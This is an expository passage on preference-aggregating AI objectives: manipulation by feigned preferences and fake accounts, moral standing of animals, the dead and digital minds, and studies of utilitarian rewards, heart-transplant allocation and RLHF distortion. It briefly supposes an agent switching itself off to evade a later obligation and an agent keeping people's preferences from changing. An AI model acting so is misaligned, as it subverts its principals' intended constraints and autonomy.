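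Suppose Ben takes some trips on his own before the agent books the joint holiday. To make the agent think he prefers the city, he has to go there instead of to the mountains, and he loses 0.3 each time. If this gets the group to the city, he gains 0.7. Pretending is therefore worthwhile if he takes two trips, because he loses only 0.6, but not if he takes three, because he loses 0.9.

In a second paper from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues prove that people in such a game have no reason to mislead the robot if they obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. This is reassuring for a robot that helps with a small part of people's work, but less so for an agent that does nearly everything. If Ben's three trips determined where the group went on its next ten holidays, he could gain 7 units by giving up 0.9.

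An agent is harder to manipulate when it learns from how people behaved before they knew about it. Google Maps learned route preferences from drivers who were presumably just trying to get somewhere. QACI and PreDCA have a similar advantage, though people who expected such a system could prepare before it started.

### Changing oneself

Ben couldn't fool Oesterheld's formula just by acting as if he preferred the city, because the formula depends on his physical structure, though he could change his own brain.

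Suppose he spends a year learning to love the city, until his utilities really are 0, 1 and 0.9. An agent that adds up the friends' current preferences will now choose the city, which makes him 0.7 better off by the preferences he had when he began. He hasn't lied to anyone, and the city now has the highest total, at 2.1, so a preference utilitarian who counts current preferences has no obvious reason to object. But if the agent adds up preferences that it reads perfectly from people's brains, people have an incentive to develop whatever preferences will get them their way. Without a common scale, they would also gain influence by wanting things more intensely. Someone who let every disappointment devastate her would count for more than a neighbour who had learned to take things calmly.

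### Pretending to be several people

Ben could also enter the random dictatorship under two names, which would raise his chance of being drawn from one in three to one in two and lower the expected total from 1.67 to 1.5. Extra accounts can shift a majority or a median too.

Duplicate accounts also defeat the Clarke–Groves payments. Suppose Ben has two accounts and uses each to report a utility of 3 for the mountains and 0 for everything else. The mountains win by 6 to 2. If we remove either account, they still win by 3 to 2, so neither account changes the result by itself and Ben gets his favourite holiday without paying. Two real people could do the same by agreeing to exaggerate.

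In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out which voting rules can withstand fake accounts. He considered rules that use rankings, treat all voters and all options alike, and never give anyone a reason to vote twice or to stay away. The most responsive of these rules draws two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. Ann, Ben and Cy don't all agree about any pair, so for them this is the same as picking a destination at random, with an expected total of 1.6.

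To do much better, an agent needs some way to verify people's identities. A company can do this more easily with annotators it hires than with anonymous users who rate a chatbot's answers.

An identity check wouldn't be enough for Oesterheld's formula. In the earlier lamp example, two switching devices outweighed a woman who wanted to sleep. A neighbour who wanted the lamp on could build those devices. They wouldn't be fake accounts, because the formula ascribes a preference for keeping the lamp on to each device. If the woman built two devices that kept turning the lamp off, he could build three more.

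## Whose preferences count?

Oesterheld's formula sums over every physical object, so a neighbour can outweigh a woman's wish to sleep by building lamp switches. An agent that counted only people would ignore the switches, but it would also ignore a dog in the same room.

Suppose Nadia owns a household robot that could vacuum at night. She would gain 3 units of utility from this, her baby would lose 2, and her dog, which is terrified of the noise, would lose 4. The robot's designer has to decide who has standing, meaning whose preferences go into the sum. If only Nadia and the baby have standing, the total is 1 and the robot vacuums. If the dog also has standing, the total is −3 and the robot waits until morning. The designer also has to choose how to weight their preferences. If the dog gets less than a quarter as much weight as Nadia and the baby each get, the robot vacuums after all. Someone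 also needs the authority to settle these questions, and that can't be the baby or the dog, although most people would say that both matter.

### One owner or all of humanity

The narrowest option is to count only the owner's preferences. She paid for the robot, she is responsible for what it does, and it can learn her preferences more easily than anyone else's. The law already limits what she may do to other people with her car, and it could similarly limit what she does with her robot. But this argument weakens as robots become more powerful, because if a robot could evade the law, everyone else would depend on how much its owner cared about them.

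Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that the programmers who happen to build a machine far more intelligent than people deserve no larger vote than anybody else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Even a completely selfish person should want the programmers to ignore Dennis's claim to the world, since she can't expect them to give it to her instead.

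Under Yudkowsky's alternative, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the machine would do what we would all want if we knew more, could think faster, had matured together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at what he had planned. So Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

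The machine would then look for wishes on which people's extrapolated selves agree. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could cancel a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make anyone fill their life with them. He treats details like these as provisional, and the extrapolation itself as only a starting procedure. If people's extrapolated selves wanted a different one, the machine would replace it or shut itself down.

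Yudkowsky starts from the roughly six billion humans alive at the time, partly because he wants to protect them. He expects far more people to live in the future, but thinks some of the most important decisions belong to people alive now, because their values will shape later generations. He also expects those values to improve. Slavery once seemed normal, and he suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages might one day seem as bad as slavery does now. So a machine that started from human wishes could end up protecting chimpanzees.

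According to Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Yudkowsky gave further reasons in 2016 for including only humans. He argued that this is simpler, and that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that we would hate the results. He also argued that if animals ought to count, humans would realise this on reflection, and that including animals from the start would be unfair to people who don't want them included. He would still include powerless humans, such as children and people who have never heard of AI.

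People have also defended the human boundary as a kind of bargain. Humans will build the machine and can refuse to cooperate, while chickens can't. An online post, *CEV*, criticises the proposal from a utilitarian standpoint and raises concerns about what extrapolated humans might conclude, but accepts that cooperation means not getting everything one wants. The need for cooperation is a good reason to compromise with powerful people, but a poor reason to think that only they matter. Tomasik rejects bargaining power as the measure of whose preferences count because it leaves animals and future generations with only what powerful people choose to give them.

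Even for humans, the proposal is far from a design. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response, objects that the proposal doesn't make clear how a machine would recognise what people want. *time to think about asi constitutions* adds that we might find the extrapolated values alien or undesirable. Yudkowsky answers part of this by saying that the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

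### Including animals directly

Moret argues that a machine that extrapolates only human wishes exposes animals to an unnecessary risk. Moret compares it to a machine that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. The chief executive or the men might, on reflection, want to treat everyone equally. Most of us would still reject both designs if we could include everyone, because the people left out would face the same kind of unnecessary risk.

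He thinks animals face a greater risk, because people tend to care less about them than about other people. Factory farming is his main evidence. If men had treated women as humans treat farm animals, we would have much less confidence in a machine that served only men's considered wishes. Even kind people might want things that are bad for animals. *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* asks how anyone can be confident that no human, after full reflection, would still want to keep parts of the Earth in their natural state or live a pastoral life among unmodified animals. Moret worries about people spreading wildlife to other planets, where animals might suffer in far greater numbers than on Earth.

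His own proposal is to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning beings that can have good or bad experiences. The machine would, for example, model a squirrel's mind and work out what the squirrel would want if it knew more and could reflect. He admits that we have no idea what this would look like. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation "long distance" if the person's present self would find the result incomprehensible, and he would give such results little power to bring anything about. Nearly everything this better-informed squirrel wanted would be long distance in that sense. But a squirrel's wish to avoid pain needs hardly any extrapolation, so a designer could include that wish without working out what else the squirrel would want.

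Yudkowsky worries about strange animal wishes, including those of predators. Moret replies that their prey would have wishes too, and that a wish to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest there is. This seems right, but it would lead to conclusions that many people would dislike. Tomasik expects that if every animal eaten alive counted equally with the people who want to preserve wilderness, total preferences would be strongly against wilderness, and he accepts this conclusion. A conservationist might consider it a reason to reject equal standing for animals, or at least object that Tomasik got this result by choosing whose preferences to count.

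Moret isn't sure that anyone should try to build his version. Trying to include animals could provoke a backlash that left them worse off. A machine that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them that might not otherwise have existed, and then fail to recognise that they were suffering.

### How much does an ant count?

Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. A reader commenting on an online version, *taking into account sentient non humans in ai ambitious*, pointed out that "sentient" has no clear lower limit and asked about amoebas and ants. If ants are included, how much weight they get is a separate question, but even a tiny weight could be decisive. Biologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If each ant counted for a hundred-thousandth as much as a person, ants together would count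 for 25 times as much as humanity.

Tomasik thinks that either consciousness or agency (acting as if one had goals) could give a being some moral weight, and that both come in degrees rather than having a sharp boundary. If aliens wanted above all to calculate digits of pi, he would care about their success, just as we would if we were the aliens. He suspects we need to give more weight to more capable brains, because otherwise plants and bacteria might dominate the sum, but he is unsure how much more.

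A being can also have strong agency but very little at stake. Tomasik imagines a creature whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. If each being's preferences are scaled from 0 to 1, the extra cookie counts as much as the difference between torture and a fulfilling life does for someone else. He would instead weigh preferences by the intensity of the feelings involved, which brings back the problem of comparing feelings between beings.

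Imagining that we might turn out to be anyone does not settle whose preferences count, because we must first decide who is included in the thought experiment and how much each of them counts. Harsanyi's observer had an equal chance of being each member of society, but Tomasik notes that we could just as well make the chance proportional to brain size or to power.

Oesterheld does not sort beings into classes of moral standing, and he contrasts this with the philosopher Peter Singer, who uses a few such classes. People have often drawn lines between classes to their own advantage, so a formula that doesn't require any is attractive. But as the lamp example showed, the formula cannot reduce a switch's influence just because the switch feels nothing.

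### The dead and the unborn

Oesterheld's sum includes every agent that ever exists, so people's preferences still count after they die. As with the friend's diary, whether a preference is satisfied doesn't depend on the person finding out, and *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines satisfaction the same way.

Tomasik gives the example of a dying grandfather who asks for his whole fortune to go to his favourite grandson. The only witness would inherit some of the money if she kept quiet, and she would give it to important charities. She has practical reasons to be honest, because people are better off when they can trust one another with their last wishes. Tomasik also leans towards thinking that ignoring the request would wrong the grandfather himself, since he wanted his grandson to have the money, not just to die believing that he would get it.

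This is persuasive for one grandfather, but there are far more dead people than living ones. Many of them wanted their descendants to keep their religion or marry within their own group. If each wish counted as much as a living person's, an agent might have to enforce customs that nobody alive supports. Extrapolation might remove some of these wishes, since people who knew more might have wanted something else. A designer could also give less weight to wishes about other people's lives, but this would weaken the grandfather's claim too.

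Future people have a stronger case for having their preferences counted, because they will have to live with the results of what the agent does. An agent that ignored them might bury toxic waste in containers designed to last only until everyone now alive has died. But the agent's choices also affect who will exist, so it can't start with a fixed list of future people and work out what they would want.

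Tomasik suggests evaluating each choice by the preferences of everyone who would exist if the agent made it. Creating a being who wished it had never existed would count against a choice. Moret considers almost the same rule and thinks it would be disastrous, because an agent could score well by creating vast numbers of minds that are very easy to satisfy.

### Replacing rocks with satisfied switches

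Oesterheld's formula has this problem even though the agent cannot change the number of terms in the sum. Every set of cells contains some structure, so building a switching device replaces one structure with another. In the earlier example, a rock contributes 0.25 at each time step whether the lamp is on or off, and the device contributes about 0.78 if the lamp is on. Replacing the rock with the device raises the total by about 0.53 at each step that the lamp is on.

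Now suppose that eight billion people each have a welfare of 0.8, and that the agent could build devices from resources the people need. For simplicity, each person and each device counts as one structure. If everyone's welfare falls to 0.25, so that each person counts for no more than a rock did, the loss is 4.4 billion at each step, and about 8.2 billion devices make up for it. If the agent instead turned each person into a single device, the total would fall by only about 0.016 per person, and it would rise if there was enough material for a few more devices.

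The problem remains even if the beings are more like us. niplav imagines that we could use genetics or upbringing to produce people who very strongly prefer to have been born. If possible people's preferences count, we would seem to have a duty to create as many of these people as we could. They might not be especially happy, because someone can want to exist without enjoying life. The being that most wants to exist might not resemble a person at all, and niplav suggests it could be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

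### Counting only those who already exist

The obvious remedy is to give new beings no standing, so that the agent gains nothing by creating them. Some philosophers hold this view, with the slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. If limiting it burdened people alive now, we might even have a moral reason not to do it.

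A milder version counts everyone but gives extra weight to people who already exist. In the device example, if existing people count ten times as much, the agent needs 82 billion devices instead of 8.2 billion. The extra weight only helps if the agent can't build 82 billion devices.

Serving existing preferences also makes it harder for people to change their minds. niplav argues that anyone with a stable preference has a reason to want to keep it, since they are more likely to get what they want if they keep wanting it. An agent that served only existing preferences might therefore try to stop them from changing. niplav doesn't expect this to matter much for humans, whose preferences probably aren't consistent enough. But that inconsistency would offer little protection against an agent powerful enough to make people's preferences consistent.

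A single odd preference could also spread. niplav describes a preference P, "I want as many copies of P as possible to exist". Suppose one person has P, and the agent partly satisfies it by creating another being with P. If the agent updates its list of existing beings, the list now includes two beings who want more copies. After 33 doublings, beings with P would outnumber eight billion humans. The agent could avoid this by fixing its list on a particular day, but then it would ignore every child born afterwards.

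Moret proposes a compromise in which the agent serves all the sentient beings that exist at each moment, including new ones as soon as they come into existence. The existing beings decide which minds to create, and since they know that newcomers will have a say, they have a reason to avoid creating billions of minds with trivial wishes. If humans wanted to fill a planet with suffering animals, the agent might begin to do so, but once the animals existed, their wish to stop suffering would count heavily.

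The animals' protection depends on the agent serving them once they exist, and the agent may have a reason to prevent that. Before then, it serves only the humans who want the animals. It can foresee that it will later serve the animals too and undo what the humans asked for. To give the humans what they want, it could send the animals to the planet and then switch itself off. A group of existing beings could also agree to create newcomers who share its opinions, which would protect the group's position if other people later changed their minds.

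### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that creating a preference and satisfying it is no better than never creating it. In a phrase Tomasik quotes, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". On this view, which Fehige calls antifrustrationism, preferences matter only when they are frustrated. Suppose an agent could make everyone want 2 + 2 to equal 4. Each of these new preferences would be satisfied at once, but few people would think the world had improved.

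This makes a satisfied device no better than no device, but Oesterheld's formula still gives a reason to build switching devices, because it also ascribes preferences to rocks. When the lamp is on, the formula gives a weight of 0.25 to the rock's preference for it to be off, so the rock's frustration is 0.25, compared with 0.02 for the device. Replacing a rock with a device therefore reduces frustration by 0.23. If each person's frustration rises from 0.2 to 0.75, about 19 billion devices offset the increase, compared with 8.2 billion before.

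If rocks had no preferences, the remedy would work for the devices. It would also imply that a happy child who had one small wish refused made the world worse by being born. An agent that minimised total frustration might even prevent all births. Suppose there would otherwise always be eight billion people, each with a frustration of 0.2 per year. Suppose also that the agent spent its resources on preventing births, leaving everyone now alive completely frustrated (1 per year) for their last 50 years. That would add 0.8 × 50 = 40 units per person. But it would save 0.2 units per person in every later year, so total frustration would be lower if humanity would otherwise have lasted more than 200 years beyond those 50.

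A designer could combine parts of both remedies. Some philosophers think we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. A rule based on this view would prevent the worst uses of digital minds, and it needn't favour extinction if the satisfaction of people who already exist also counts. But it would treat a future full of flourishing people as no better than an empty one, unless people alive now prefer the former. Tomasik, who describes himself as a negative utilitarian, is sure that creating a frustrated preference is bad but unsure whether creating a satisfied one is good.

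### Requiring sentience

A designer could instead count only beings that can feel, which would exclude the rocks and the switches. It would also exclude an intelligent alien or machine that pursued its goals without feeling anything. If a friend's wish about her diary matters even when she will never feel the violation, preference utilitarianism needs an additional reason to care whether someone with a wish can feel at all. A defender could say that feeling makes someone a moral patient, and that all of a moral patient's preferences matter. This is coherent, but it implies that a creature that could feel only a slight itch would gain full standing for all its wishes, even those about distant galaxies.

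The requirement also doesn't stop an agent from building sentient minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers exclude preferences that seem unreasonable, or require people to endorse their own preferences, but a designer could get around both restrictions by giving the minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfying them in virtual reality with few resources. These minds could endorse their wishes and smile when they came true.

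### Digital minds with enormous claims

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could benefit from resources much more efficiently than humans do. Copying software is quick, and a digital mind wouldn't need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. On faster hardware, a mind might also experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think the time a mind experiences is what matters for its welfare. Oesterheld's formula counts physical time steps instead, so running a mind faster wouldn't by itself give it more terms in the sum.

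Digital minds make Nozick's utility monster easier to take seriously, because a very large number of moderately good digital lives would have the same effect as a single life a million times better than ours. A simple utilitarian would then have to give these minds all our resources, even if humanity died out. Even people who reject utilitarianism could face a version of the problem. If a government gave every human and digital mind an equal basic income, rapid copying could push the payment below what a human needs to survive.

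Copying could also decide elections. A mind with enough money might make a million copies of itself, and each copy would seem entitled to a vote. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world in which people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. In that world, we would probably limit reproduction or require parents to set aside money for each child. They suggest that the original mind might have to share its vote with its copies, giving each of a million copies about a millionth of a vote.

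Limiting the votes of copied agents prevents anyone from buying an election by making copies, but the copies might go on to live different lives and develop different opinions. The limit also affects only their say in decisions. If the copies are moral patients, a utilitarian sum still includes the full interests of every copy, even if there are a million, just as it includes the interests of a baby who can't vote.

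Shulman and Bostrom think a generous compromise is possible. If super-efficient digital minds got 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans got 0.01 per cent, a utilitarian would lose almost nothing. Digital minds could also make the world so much richer that humans might consider their 0.01 per cent more than 90 per cent as good as having everything. The compromise would be hard to sustain, because an agent that maximises total utility would still take the humans' share for a slight gain. Someone would have to build that share into the agent's objective or protect it in some other way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They recognise that designing someone to consent is troubling, but point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

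AI companies have begun to take positions on whether their current systems might matter morally. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models, and that August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. Its January 2026 constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that there was no evidence that current systems were conscious. He wanted companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious, partly because people would start to campaign for their rights. An agent that adds up preferences would need much more than these positions, including a weight for each system and a way to count the systems. It couldn't simply rely on the preferences that the systems report, because the companies that train them also influence those reports.

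### Why designers have to choose

In a 2020 paper that Moret quotes, the researcher Seth Baum argues that designers have to settle three matters themselves and cannot leave them to the machine: standing (whose views the machine includes), measurement (how it identifies those views) and aggregation (how it combines them).

The designer of Nadia's robot could have it ask the household whether the dog's preferences should count. But the robot would first need to know who belongs to the household and whether the dog's whimpering counts as an answer. If it asks only Nadia, she may say no. If it counts the dog's reaction to the vacuum cleaner as a vote, the result could be different. Asking everyone how to combine the answers raises the same questions again.

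Yudkowsky comes closest to avoiding the choice, because people's extrapolated selves could change the procedure and admit animals later. He admits, though, that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. If they all led to nearly the same one, it wouldn't matter much who was included at the start. Nobody knows which is true, so a designer who starts with only humans is taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. A designer can also make this choice without noticing, for example by having Nadia's robot learn only from spoken instructions, which would leave out the baby and the dog.

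## What has been found when such objectives were given to real systems?

In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described Jeremy, a program named after Bentham. The user entered some possible actions and estimated, for each person affected, how intense the resulting pleasure or displeasure would be, how long it would last and how likely it was. Jeremy multiplied the three numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The user still had to decide who was affected and how one person's pleasure compared with another's. Later systems automate more of this work, but only in narrow settings.

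### Rewards that count someone else's payoff

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that every reinforcement learner already resembles a hedonistic act utilitarian, because it judges actions by the reward they lead to, as Bentham judged them by pleasure. Both maximise, but a utilitarian also adds up the good of different people. A chess program's reward, for example, depends only on winning and doesn't include its opponent's welfare.

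Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi put the other player's payoff into the reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, published in 2025, they trained a language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect. The utilitarian reward for a round was

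r = own payoff + other player's payoff

Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then raises the total by 2 whatever the other player does, so an agent that maximises the total will cooperate every time, even with someone who always defects and leaves it with nothing.

The training taught the model to cooperate, and it could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of what the model learned carried over to other simple two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025), a paper on training models in ethical reasoning, questions whether this proves much, because the training was long and the test games resembled the original. In the prisoner's dilemma, "raise the total" and "always cooperate" lead to the same moves, so only a game in which they lead to different moves can show which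 rule the model has learned.

Even an agent that had learned to raise the total payoff would be far from knowing how to improve the world, because the game has only two players and two possible moves, and it specifies each player's payoff on a common scale.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a small language model on conversations using a reward they call social welfare. The reward is √(U × L), where U is the user's utility and L is the model's own, both calculated with formulas fixed in advance. Half of U depends on the quality of the answer, and the rest on keeping the answer short and the reasoning quick. L also includes quality and length, but 40% of it depends on whether the model analyses the conversation as a game in the required way. Before answering, the model has to write out a table of payoffs for itself and the user. During training, it sometimes gave both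 sides identical payoffs throughout the table, which made the problem trivial, so they encouraged it to make the payoffs differ.

Social welfare, as the paper defines it, rose by 7.2 per cent compared with other methods on tasks like those in training, and real users' satisfaction rose by 11.3 per cent. The reward therefore seems to make a better assistant. But it considers only one user at a time, and the user's "utility" is a set of weights that the designers chose. The reward also isn't the sum of the user's and the model's utilities. It is 0.3 when the user has 0.9 and the model has 0.1, but 0.5 when each has 0.5, although the total is the same.

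### Telling a model to be utilitarian

A designer can give a language model an objective in the prompt, without training the model on it. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) includes such a prompt, for use before a questionnaire on moral values. The prompt states that the model is a utilitarian and believes that "optimal actions produce greatest good for the greatest number of people". This wording is ambiguous. If the model can give either ten people 1 unit of utility each or two people 8 units each, the first option helps more people but the second produces more good. Also, a questionnaire can show which principles a model endorses, but not whether it would act on them.

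*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites studies in which language models judged the same moral dilemma differently from one attempt to the next, or after superficial changes in wording. The paper therefore proposes measuring whether an agent follows a coherent policy. Rewording a dilemma doesn't change the outcomes, so unless the options are tied, a model that changes its verdict isn't maximising any fixed utility function over outcomes.

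*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In these games, everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player can gain more by holding back. The agents often didn't make the moral choice even when the story around the game made it explicit, particularly when it would lower their own payoff. Because each agent had its own payoff to consider, their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent whose only goal is to maximise the total for everyone. A direct test of a utilitarian instruction would need to vary the wording, the stakes and the number of people affected, and check whether the model's choices are all consistent with maximising a single total.

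### A utility function for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole process, from asking people what they want to optimising a policy for the combined answer. The policy decides which patient on the US waiting list gets each donor heart.

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of a whole organ allocation system, whereas earlier studies often asked which of two patients should come first. They wanted people to choose the goals and a computer to work out how to meet them. In one comparison, the second option offered 10.4 extra years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 under the first, and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But patients from disadvantaged communities would get 55 fewer transplants a year.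 Respondents could choose either option or answer that it was too close to call.

The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Some such assumption is necessary. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that more of a good outcome is never worse, finding the best result for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Six outcomes may still be manageable, but an objective of improving the world would have to cover far more.

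A program chose each question based on the previous answers and needed about 40 questions per person. Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey. Each then answered ten more questions, and the fitted weights predicted 76 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent when questions with nearly tied predictions were excluded. Thirteen people had also written explanations, which the researchers gave to language models along with those people's answers. The best model predicted 79 per cent of the further answers, compared with 82 per cent for the fitted weights.

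The researchers averaged everyone's weights and used the result as the objective. For the first three months of 2019, they computed the allocation that would have been best with hindsight, and trained a neural network to imitate it without hindsight. They then tested the network in a simulation of the rest of that year. The table compares it with the current policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life:

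| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Most years gained | Optimised policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
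| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles per donor (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Overall utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The optimised policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy. But the simple rule reached 92 per cent without using anyone's answers, so most of the improvement over the current policy came from pursuing years of life, which had the largest weight. The other preferences added about three percentage points, and the clearest change was a higher transplant rate for disadvantaged communities.

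The average also depends on how the researchers put people on a common scale. Their method rescales each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1. Someone who cares about only one outcome then has a single weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about all six has six weights of about 0.41, which add up to 2.45. If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, both people would have the same total. Zilberstein and colleagues mention this scale as an alternative, and neither is obviously fairer.

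It is also unclear whose preferences the policy satisfies. The respondents were judging what should happen to patients in general, so they mostly expressed what Dworkin calls external preferences. An objective built from these is closer to an average of 26 people's moral opinions than to the summed preferences of the people who need hearts.

### Does RLHF maximise total utility when everyone is honest?

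RLHF also combines the preferences of many people, on a much larger scale. Labellers can distort the result by answering strategically, but the result can be wrong even if everyone marks the answer they really prefer. In the earlier 70/30 example, the pooled comparisons favoured a majority with a mild preference over a minority with much more at stake. This happens because, as a preference gets stronger, the chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer rises steeply at first and then hardly at all.

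Suppose a chatbot can answer in style A or in many other styles. For 19 per cent of users, A is worth 1 and every other style is worth 0. For the remaining 81 per cent, A is worth 0 and every other style is worth 0.1. A's average utility is therefore 0.19, and that of any other style is 0.081. In the noisy-choice model with β = 5 (β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer), users who prefer A choose it over style B 99 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses B 62 per cent of the time. Overall, A is chosen in 49.5 per cent of these comparisons, so RLHF scores B higher, and users get less than half the utility that A would have given them.

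If A had slightly more fans, just under 20 per cent, either style would be equally likely to be chosen in every comparison. If each person made only one comparison, the data would then show no difference between A and the other styles, however many people took part.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use populations like this to prove a limit on what any method can achieve. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

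(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because they reveal less about how strong each preference is. Asking each person several questions could help in principle, since the answers might show that the same people keep choosing A. But the limit still applies to any method that avoids favouring an answer that loses to every other answer, as most methods that people consider reasonable do.

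Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than scoring each answer individually. RLHF does worse. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion can be about β when β is large, and is never more than the square of the formula above (about 6.4 when β is 5).

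The penalty can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Suppose there are three styles, and nearly all the comparisons involve C, which the starting model almost never produces. With β still at 5, 97 per cent of people give A a utility of 0.2, B 0 and C 1, while the other 3 per cent give B 1 and the others 0. B beats C 3.6 per cent of the time and A beats C only 3.2 per cent, because the people who like B almost always choose it. RLHF therefore scores B above A. C would be the best choice, but the penalty keeps the model from producing it often, so the model uses B instead. B has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.194 for A.

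In this case RLHF favours a tiny minority, so it doesn't always favour the majority. The result depends on which answers people happened to compare. Gölz and colleagues point out that the leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the same statistical method, so its top model could in theory be much less useful to people on average than a lower-ranked one.

### How large the loss is in practice

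The sign estimator, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed in October 2025, tries to correct the bias by changing how the reward model learns. They show that, under certain conditions, ordinary RLHF averages people's preferences but gives more weight to people whose choices are more variable. For a given pair of answers, a person's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick the first answer. This is about 0.20 for someone who picks it 73 per cent of the time and 0.02 for someone who picks it 98 per cent of the time, so the less decided person counts about ten times as much.

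Ordinary RLHF is trained to match how often each answer wins, while the sign estimator is trained only to predict which answer wins more than half the time. Its guarantee avoids the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved by assuming that preferences are symmetric around the average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how likely each was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. The researchers measured the angle between the estimated average preferences and the true ones, where 0° would be a perfect match and 90° would mean the two were unrelated. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41° even though the simulated preferences didn't meet the symmetry assumption, but 41° is still a large error. The preferences treated as true in this test were also a language model's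 guesses, and the real people might have chosen differently.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used real ratings. A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers, and their method learns to do this for groups that overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. It matches the best possible limit in every group at once. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. They then calculated the distortion for whichever of six groups did worst:

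| Method | Distortion in the worst-served group |
| --- | --- |
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 |
| An equal chance of each coffee, with no learning | 1.12 |
| Nash learning, same mixture for everyone | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility across all the drinkers, but it served the worst-off group less well than handing out coffee at random. All these losses were modest, even though the simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a situation in which the theoretical limit is infinite. These methods may therefore do much better on real preferences than in the worst case, but the test also kept every method fairly close to giving each coffee an equal chance, which limited how badly any of them could do.

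Serving people differently works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. It wouldn't help Ana and Ben, who share a lawn that either has a tree or doesn't. Many of the most important outcomes under a general objective, such as the climate, are shared in the same way.

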